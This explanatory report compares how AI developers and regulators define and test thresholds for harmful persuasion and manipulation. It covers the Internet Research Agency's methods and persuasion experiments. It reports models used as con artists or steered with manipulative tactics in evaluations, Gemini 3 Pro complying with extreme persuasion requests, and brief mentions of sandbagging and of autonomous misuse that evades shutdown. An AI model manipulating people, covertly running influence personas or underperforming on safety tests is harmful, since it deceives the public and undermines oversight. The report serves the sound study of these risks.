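# AI persuasion thresholds and low-cost influence operations

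## What are influence operations, and what is a capability threshold?

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population believes, discusses or does. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and private firms sell them as a service. Research on online operations grew quickly after Russia used fake social media accounts to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write posts for such accounts and converse with anyone who replies. Some companies that build these models now count large-scale manipulation among the severe risks they test for. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which these companies commit to extra safeguards.

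Definitions of an influence operation vary. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early study of what language models might do for propagandists, counts only covert or deceptive efforts, regardless of who is behind the message or whether it is true. Disinformation is narrower because it covers only false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accordingly treats disinformation campaigns as one kind of influence operation.

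Suppose a government wants a neighbouring country to drop its plans for a dam. It opens an account in the name of an invented farmer and posts accurate figures from the published environmental study. A language model could write those posts without making anything up, and readers might change their minds because the figures are good evidence. The only lie is that a farmer is posting them, so a fact-checker would find nothing in the posts to correct.

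Real operations have also used authentic material. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind many of the fake accounts of 2016, shared genuine posts from Black American media to build an audience (DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, 2018).

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term for influence that a person could at least in theory resist. Persuasion takes two forms. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the quality of a person's decisions. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case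 of manipulation. Much manipulation involves no false belief, such as exploiting a person's fear or guilt.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts two models that advise on a medical decision. One gives the patient facts that help them choose well, and the other uses fear to push them into a harmful choice. The invented farmer is harder to classify. The posts use rational persuasion, but El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresenting one's identity as a mechanism of deception, so the operation still manipulates its readers.

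The same taxonomy distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is done by the manipulation itself, which undermines a person's ability to reason even if nothing bad follows. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do, and both forms of persuasion can cause it. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat better, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. This would be outcome harm without process harm. A fitness coach who shames a client into healthy exercise causes process harm, even though the exercise is good for the client.

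El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, because most real attempts at persuasion mix the two. The coach in their example may cite the medical evidence and shame the client in the same session. This makes manipulation hard to measure, since a change of mind does not show whether rational persuasion or manipulation caused it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore measure two things separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the model, relative to a comparison group. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in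 the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, so a model can score high on efficacy without deceiving anyone.

### How an operation runs

The Internet Research Agency is a good example because its methods are unusually well documented and it worked without language models. A US grand jury indicted the agency, two other companies and thirteen Russians in February 2018, and BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces the full indictment. The charges are allegations, and the U.S. Department of Justice noted in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* that the accused were presumed innocent. But the charges about the agency's working methods match what former employees told journalists and the data the platforms gave the US Senate.

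CSET divides a disinformation campaign into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the point where targets change their minds or act. The agency's work fits a slightly simpler list of six stages.

1. Choosing aims and audiences. The agency's stated goal was to spread distrust of the candidates and of the political system. From 2014 its staff tracked the size and activity of American political groups online, and in June of that year two employees toured nine states to gather intelligence. An American activist who took the operators for compatriots advised them to concentrate on "purple states", where either party can win.

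2. Making content. Writers received "technical tasks" each morning: a news item, some background and the conclusion their comments should reach. Much of what they wrote had no politics in it. One former employee described posts about cakes and music, with a political post dropped in now and then.

3. Creating personas and accounts. Staff opened hundreds of social media accounts under invented American identities, as well as themed pages such as "Blacktivist" and "Secured Borders". They rented servers in the United States to hide where they were, and they used stolen identities to open payment accounts.

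4. Distributing. Employees worked day and night shifts to match American time zones. Main accounts published the material, and auxiliary accounts linked to it and reposted it. The agency also bought advertisements.

5. Replying to people. DiResta and colleagues describe personas, run by people and not by software, that joined live conversations with journalists, celebrities and ordinary users. Some went much further. Operators posing as activists wrote to campaign volunteers, organised rallies and paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck.

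6. Measuring results. The agency tracked audience size, likes and comments, and its managers reviewed posts to check that they sounded American. An internal review in September 2016 criticised whoever ran "Secured Borders" for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton. Numbers like these record attention. Whether anybody's opinion changed is a separate matter, and the agency's metrics could not settle it.

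Most of the paid labour went into writing posts and comments and maintaining the personas. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* cites an estimate of 400 employees in 2015, working twelve-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts per shift. Comments made up more than nine-tenths of her quota and were meant to make those posts look lively. Savchuk did not work on the US desk, where the proportions may have been different. Leaked instructions from 2014 also called for high volume, with ten Twitter accounts per person and fifty tweets a day.

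The spending figures support the same conclusion. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) summarises an investigation by the Russian magazine RBC, which put the US desk at up to 90 people at its peak, earning $1,400 to $2,100 a month. RBC estimated salaries at close to $1 million a year, compared with $200,000 for advertisements and for hiring American activists. The salary estimate looks low, since 90 people on the lowest wage would cost about $1.5 million over a full year, though the desk was not always at its peak. The Senate committee compares about $100,000 of Facebook advertising over two years with running costs of roughly $1.25 million a month, which also covered work aimed at Russians and at other countries. The two totals differ widely, but advertising is a small part of both.

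### What a capability threshold is for

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that a developer commits to testing for before releasing new models, and to adding safeguards for if a model has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set such thresholds and compare test results with them.

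Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds for severe harm Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need. If a model reaches the level, two kinds of safeguard apply. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can remove any protection built into the model. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse and closing the accounts of people who attempt it.

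This approach lets a developer act before anyone is harmed, but the developer has to judge the danger largely from tests, whose conditions may differ a good deal from real use.

Models also improve between rounds of testing, so Google sets alert thresholds somewhat below its CCLs to warn that a later model may soon reach the CCL itself. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means safeguards. The model may still be a long way from the CCL, and if the assessment finds this, Google may simply move the alert threshold.

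Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than with the tools available without it. For its misuse thresholds, Google counts the additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. The size of the uplift depends heavily on what is measured. If an operator's ten writers produce 1,000 comments a day and can produce 20,000 with a model, the uplift in comments written is twentyfold. But if the platform's spam filters let through only 1,000 a day in either case, and the comments are no better than before, there is no uplift in what the public sees. Uplift also depends on the baseline, since a new model may offer much more than no AI at all but hardly more than a model anyone can already download.

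### How to read a persuasion result

In persuasion experiments, participants often rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a model while a control group does not, and everyone rates the statement again. The percentage-point effect is the difference between the two groups' average shifts. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that talked to the model finishes at 58 while the control group finishes at 53, the effect is 5 points, because 3 points of the 8-point shift would have happened without the model.

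A 5-point effect is a difference between group averages, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The table below shows three imaginary groups of 100 people. In each, the average rises from 50 to 55, while the control group's average stays at 50.

| Where people start | What happens | People who cross the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 30, 50 at 70 | Everyone moves up 5 points | 0 |
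| 50 people at 30, 50 at 70 | Ten people jump from 30 to 80, nobody else moves | 10 |
| 50 people at 48, 50 at 52 | Everyone moves up 5 points | 50 |

The average alone does not distinguish these cases. It also does not measure how long the change lasts or whether anyone acts on it. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people act by adding tasks in which participants could commit themselves to a cause or put money behind their view.

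The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards chosen to favour one side. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, which is a harder test than a comparison with people who saw nothing.

### Persuading one person and running an operation

Discussions of the risk often merge two separate questions: how well a model persuades one person in conversation, and whether it can run a whole operation cheaply. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* lists four things that propagandists need: a model must exist, they must have access to it, they must have a way to spread what it writes, and the material must affect its audience. Persuasion experiments provide evidence about the effect on an audience but take for granted that the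 material reaches one. The participants in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues signed up through crowd-working platforms and exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. An operator on social media has to find people, keep the accounts from being closed, and win the attention of users who are scrolling past.

King explains that Google's threshold for manipulation concerns direct interaction between people and a model. Most of the agency's output instead consisted of posts and comments that readers came across without asking for them. Some operations try to distract people rather than persuade them. They flood a discussion with other material so that an unwelcome story gets less notice, and the quality of each message hardly matters.

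Cost depends mostly on labour. The agency's salaried writers worked to a quota, and a model could take over much of their writing even if its arguments were no better than theirs.

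## How do companies and regulators define dangerous persuasion?

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) graded how dangerous a model's persuasion was by the quality of human persuasion it could match cheaply. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a polished podcast, usually takes people a lot of work. OpenAI reasoned that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. Later definitions, including OpenAI's own, have mostly left cost out.

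### OpenAI's four levels

The framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion as one of four categories, next to cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The category covered fixed texts as well as conversations. OpenAI also placed deception there, along with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or information. It set four levels:

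- Low: the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. Such articles are already common and do little, so OpenAI expected cheap ones to make a negligible difference.
- Medium: the content matches typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared this to hiring a "large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", which could help biased journalists, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scammers.
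- High: the content is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: the content can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI described this as a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

OpenAI allowed itself to release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to keep developing one only if it scored high or lower. The company had described the problem of cheap influence operations well, but it set its limit at exceptional persuasiveness. A model that could write Ludmila Savchuk's quota of comments at the Internet Research Agency for next to nothing would therefore probably have been rated low or medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

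The medium level would be much easier to test than the high level. A researcher could test the medium level fairly well by paying strangers to argue with one group of participants, having a model argue with another group and comparing the results. The definition of the high level does not specify who counts as a country-wide change agent. The people who come to mind, such as party leaders and the heads of mass movements, persuade partly through fame, organisation and years of repetition, and an experiment on a model's text would not measure those factors. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels from medium upwards speculative.

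### The removal in April 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), no longer tracks persuasion. The remaining categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
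- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria but did not specify which ones they fail. Severity looks like the hardest to meet, since a foreign government could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying wealth on the required scale. The "net new" criterion would be easier to meet, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. For example, if an operation needed 400 employees in 2015 and a model lets a much poorer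 group run it with ten, that could qualify as new even if the messages were no better than before.

OpenAI said it made the change because many persuasion risks need solutions at the level of systems or society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the Model Spec (a document on how OpenAI's models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. All three apply regardless of how persuasive a model is, so a propagandist can lose an account for breaking the rules even with a weak model.

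OpenAI also created a list of research categories for capabilities that might qualify for tracking later. The list included nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests), but not persuasion. Part of the old persuasion category remains under "long-range autonomy", because a model carrying out a long cyberattack on its own might have to trick people.

The framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising it in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

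### Google's threshold, clause by clause

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the level as part of version 3.0. Google kept it in version 3.1 (April 2026) under the name "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)". The company says that research into manipulation as a severe risk is nascent and warns that it may change the level substantially.

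A model reaches the level in Google's framework if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". Google defines neither adverb. "Systematically" presumably means that the model succeeds across many people or attempts. "Substantially" concerns the size of the change, but Google doesn't specify how many points people must move on an agreement scale or what share of them must act differently, so readers could disagree about whether a 5-point shift counts. Taken literally, the "and" between beliefs and behaviour excludes a model that changes what people think if nobody acts on it.

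The change must happen "in identified high stakes contexts", so the same shift could count if it concerns a medical treatment but not if it concerns a brand of toothpaste. "Identified" suggests that Google picks the contexts in advance, but version 3.1 does not list them.

The persuasion must also happen over the course of interactions with the model, so posts that people scroll past are hard to fit under the definition. A fake persona that answers comments fits, even if the people it talks to don't know that a model is writing.

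The last clause requires that the change would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a disaster can count as much as a near-certain smaller harm. Google doesn't specify how many deaths or dollars of damage count as "severe", whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework does.

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, but Google uses a different baseline when it decides whether to release a model. If a competitor had already released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google's model would still reach the level, because the competitor's model does not exist in the comparison world. But Google could judge the release acceptable on the grounds that one more such model adds little risk. It would have to support that judgement with a safety case, a written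 argument that safeguards and circumstances keep the risk acceptable.

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for protecting the weights of models that reach this threshold. The number comes from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, and the plus stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google added the plus in version 3.1. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so security measures that would greatly damage innovation are not justified. Google does not name these defences in the framework or cite evidence that they work. It recommends the same security level for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, and higher levels only for models that speed up or automate AI research.

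Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these for CBRN threats and for misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, but not yet for manipulation. Many influence operations would fall into this gap. Most people would consider an operation that helps to turn a regional vote a significant harm, but Google might not consider it severe.

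The definition contains so few numbers that a lot depends on who interprets it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version better than the last but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google still uses the threshold, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes more than ten pages to assessing the model against it.

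### The European Union's Code of Practice

European regulators listed manipulation as a risk before Google added its threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law. *AI Act Documents* reproduces a statement in which the drafters of the Code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk.

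The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition includes models that significantly enhance the ability to do this, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. The Commission is concerned that such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

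The Code's definition is broader than Google's. A change in beliefs is enough, even if nobody acts on it, and the target can be very small. In the example of the dam, an operator might ignore the public and send one minister a stream of tailored messages from invented constituents. The Code covers this because the minister is a high-stakes decision-maker. Google's level might cover it too, but only if Google had identified government decisions as a high-stakes context.

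The invented farmer who posts accurate figures is a harder case under the Code. Readers cannot tell who is influencing them, which counts towards manipulation. But the figures are true, and it is debatable whether changing one's mind because of good evidence counts as distortion. El-Sayed and colleagues separate rational from non-rational persuasion. The Code's definition lists persuasion alongside deception without making that separation, so the distinction depends entirely on the word "distortion".

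Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the Code, describes two ways signatories must identify risks: a structured search for risks specific to the model, and the fixed list of four. For each risk, they then develop scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it or hold the model back. They report their assessment to the EU's AI Office and keep monitoring the model after release.

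The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the law underlying the Code, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that never signed the Code, which must show by other means that they meet their obligations.

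Article 5 of the Act separately bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban concerns what a particular system does to people, whereas the Code also covers what a model would enable someone to do, before anyone has done it.

### How the category came back at OpenAI

The Code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's written policies, though not into the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses in 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, covers the same four risks as the Code. It defines harmful manipulation as risks from the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which closely follows the Commission's wording but omits beliefs. It goes further than the Commission or Google by explicitly including the use of models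 "to conduct influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns".

OpenAI sets no threshold for harmful manipulation, the category whose definition best fits influence operations. For cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, it describes three tiers each, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. For harmful manipulation, it provides a short paragraph in which it calls its approach exploratory and refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. This seems to fall short of the measurable tiers that the Code requires.

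OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before release. This is a reasonable argument because a request for 200 comments about a dam looks harmless by itself, and the operation becomes visible only when an investigator sees which accounts post them. But monitoring does not replace a threshold, because it can only catch misuse that has already begun.

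The framework's measure of harm is also poorly suited to influence operations. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. An influence operation usually consists of thousands of small acts over months or years, and harm to a democratic process has no obvious dollar value. The definition is not limited to risks that meet these thresholds, so a manipulated election could still count, but there is no other figure to judge it by.

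### California's law

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Anthropic, which has published its own framework under the law, explains that developers of the most advanced models must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law does not list persuasion or manipulation among those risks. A catastrophic risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

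California's law counts theft by false pretences as theft, so it could cover a model that ran a fraud by itself if one incident caused more than $1 billion in losses. Political influence operations do not fit any of the law's categories, so it gives developers no legal reason to set a threshold for them. The EU Code is the more likely reason that manipulation appears in frameworks companies wrote to satisfy both the law and the Code.

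### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through a similar change. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers harmful manipulation and sets out a tiered system for evaluating models against this and other risks. The company describes the framework as its answer to SB 53 and other regulations, and the voluntary policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, as its view of best practice.

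Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from July 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but has no persuasion category. Meta also declined to sign the EU Code in 2025, so it has not promised to assess the Code's four risks. The AI Act still requires it to assess systemic risks in general.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It contains a limit on lying: xAI's models should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. This has little to do with influence operations, because a model can follow a propagandist's instructions while being perfectly honest with the propagandist. xAI did sign the safety chapter of the EU Code, which commits it to assessing harmful manipulation anyway.

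Microsoft is in much the same position. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 tracks CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, but not persuasion. However, the company signed the full Code. Both companies must therefore assess manipulation under EU rules, although neither includes it in its own list of potentially catastrophic risks.

### The definitions side by side

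The table leaves out OpenAI's low level, which was meant to describe models that pose no significant problem.

| Definition | Actor | Ability | Target | Comparison baseline | Size of harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, medium | Anyone; examples include campaigns and scammers | Content as persuasive as typical human work | Not stated | Typical human content or a random person | No figure; could affect politics and marketing | Not in the definition; the rationale mentions a "very cheap" workforce |
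| OpenAI, 2023, high | Not stated | Content as persuasive as a country-wide change agent | A country, by implication | A human change agent | No figure; could dramatically affect elections | Not in the definition |
| OpenAI, 2023, critical | Not stated | Makes people act against their natural interest | Almost anyone | None, though OpenAI calls it superhuman | No figure; control of nation-states | Not in the definition |
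| Google, 2026 | Anyone who misuses the model | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour through interaction | People in identified high-stakes contexts | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale", no figure | None |
| European Commission, 2025 | Not stated | Strategic distortion through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None | No figure; harm to democracy and fundamental rights | None |
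| OpenAI, 2026 | Not stated | No level set; names influence operations and election interference | Public opinion and democratic processes | None | General figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion | None |

None of these definitions includes a cost threshold. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it assumed that content would be almost free, but it never specified how much cheaper an operation would have to become for the savings alone to be dangerous.

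Both companies have included cost or working time in thresholds for other risks. Google's threshold for automating AI research requires a model to do the work of any Google research team "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the medium level for cybersecurity if it raised operators' productivity on key tasks by a set amount, for example by saving more than half their time. OpenAI gave Russian disinformation groups as an example of actors who might benefit. A similar rule for influence operations would compare the hours of work a campaign takes with and without the model.

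A threshold based on cost could give a considerably different result from one based on persuasive ability. At the lowest wage that RBC reported, the 90 people on the Internet Research Agency's US desk would have cost $126,000 a month. If nine people with a model could produce the same posts and run the same accounts, the wage bill would fall to $12,600, a tenfold reduction before the price of the model. The posts would be no more persuasive, so the model would be no closer to the ability that Google describes.

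No definition in the table describes running a whole operation either. OpenAI's 2026 framework names influence operations as a use of models, but not as a task whose stages a model must be able to complete. Its cyber tiers are much more specific. A model reaches the second tier if, for instance, it automates cyber operations end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy given only a general goal. The equivalent for influence would be a model that, given the goal of stopping a dam, chooses the audience, builds the personas, posts, replies to people and adjusts its approach based on the results.

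Google expects its risk assessments to include abilities that matter across several risks, such as agency and tool use, so its staff may consider whether a manipulative model can also manage accounts. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked autonomy as its own category and noted that autonomous models could run large-scale misuse that adapts and evades attempts to shut it down. But OpenAI scored each category separately, so a model with medium persuasion and medium autonomy would have qualified for release, even though the two together might be enough for an influence operation.

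## How do developers test a model against the threshold?

Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation by recruiting people online and having a model try to change their minds. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports that the model had some influence on people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but too little to reach the alert threshold. The card gives no figures for this. Google has described the method much more fully for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. Before that, OpenAI tried several other ways of measuring persuasion.

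### OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI tested its models against the four levels of its first framework until it dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. In August 2024, it compared how much political articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o changed people's opinions with how much articles by professional writers did. The model's material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive than the human articles in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's text medium, just over the threshold for that level. It also tested GPT-4o's voice on about 3,800 people. Live conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and OpenAI rated the voice low.

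From late 2024 OpenAI relied on cheaper tests. One used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked human graders to score both for persuasiveness. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile, meaning a random reply from the model had an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a random human reply. OpenAI would have considered anything above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman. But the graders judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody checked whether it changed the original poster's mind.

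The other two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. GPT-4.5 got some money in 57% of conversations in early 2025, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without noticing that this is the aim, and GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. It's hard to say what either figure means for people, since GPT-4o may be much easier or much harder to fool than a person.

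OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, so it could release all three.

### Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google's test measures whether people change their minds. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated the direction and strength of their opinion on a topic as a number. Then 421 of them talked with a chatbot, while the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion again, and then had the chance to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

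The chatbot had instructions to talk the person into a particular position, along with a list of optional manipulative tactics. Ordinary users would rarely see the model behave like this, but Google wanted to know what it could do for someone trying to misuse it.

On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards. It did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold. The report does not give the threshold's value, so readers can't check how far the model was from it.

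The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro offers limited reassurance because Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. If the older model were already dangerous, a newer model that matched it would be dangerous too. The lack of a difference between the models might also reflect the sample size, though that is a separate question about what evidence the threshold needs. The most important factor in the verdict is the model's distance from the alert threshold, which Google did not report.

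Google also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, in the logs of these conversations and in conversations where a second chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no sign that using them more often made the model more effective. It bases its verdict mainly on how effective the model is, because the threshold is about what a person could achieve by misusing it.

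An outside group then sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any tricks to get around its refusals. This is very different from the outside group's result, but both could be right, because the group may have made different kinds of requests. Neither result shows how well the model's arguments work, though a propagandist also needs a model that will comply.

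### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues used the same basic method on Gemini 3 Pro with a much larger sample. They studied three topics in each of three countries, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

In the public policy task, participants considered a real national controversy, such as live facial recognition by the police in Britain or federal funding for public broadcasters in the US. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the funds and the supplements, so participants had no settled opinions about them.

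About a third of the participants in each domain read slanted cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them or make things up. The paper calls this non-explicit steering. The rest talked to a model instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, which the paper calls explicit steering.

Each participant's belief was measured in one of two ways, depending on where they started. If the cards or the model argued against their view, they had to cross the midpoint of the scale to count as having changed sides. If the argument supported their view, or they started exactly at 50, they had to move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs can give odd results, since a person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having changed sides but one who moves from 10 to 45 does not.

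Participants then received two requests. One was for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser. The other involved money from their bonus for taking part. In the policy studies, for example, they could give some or all of £3, $3 or ₹180 to a campaign group, which was also invented.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Among people who initially opposed what the policy cards argued, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, so the odds of changing sides were 0.46. With the explicitly steered model, the odds were nearly even, about 2.1 times as high. The share of people who changed sides rose from 31% to 49%, so it did not double even though the odds did.

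The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts, with all three countries combined. The two odds ratios compare each version of the model with the cards.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratios (non-explicit, explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39, 1.46 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83, 2.10 |
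| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25, 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53, 4.76 |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05, 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16, 1.20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38, 1.52 |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73, 1.04 |
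| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79, 1.42 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05, 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02, 1.16 |

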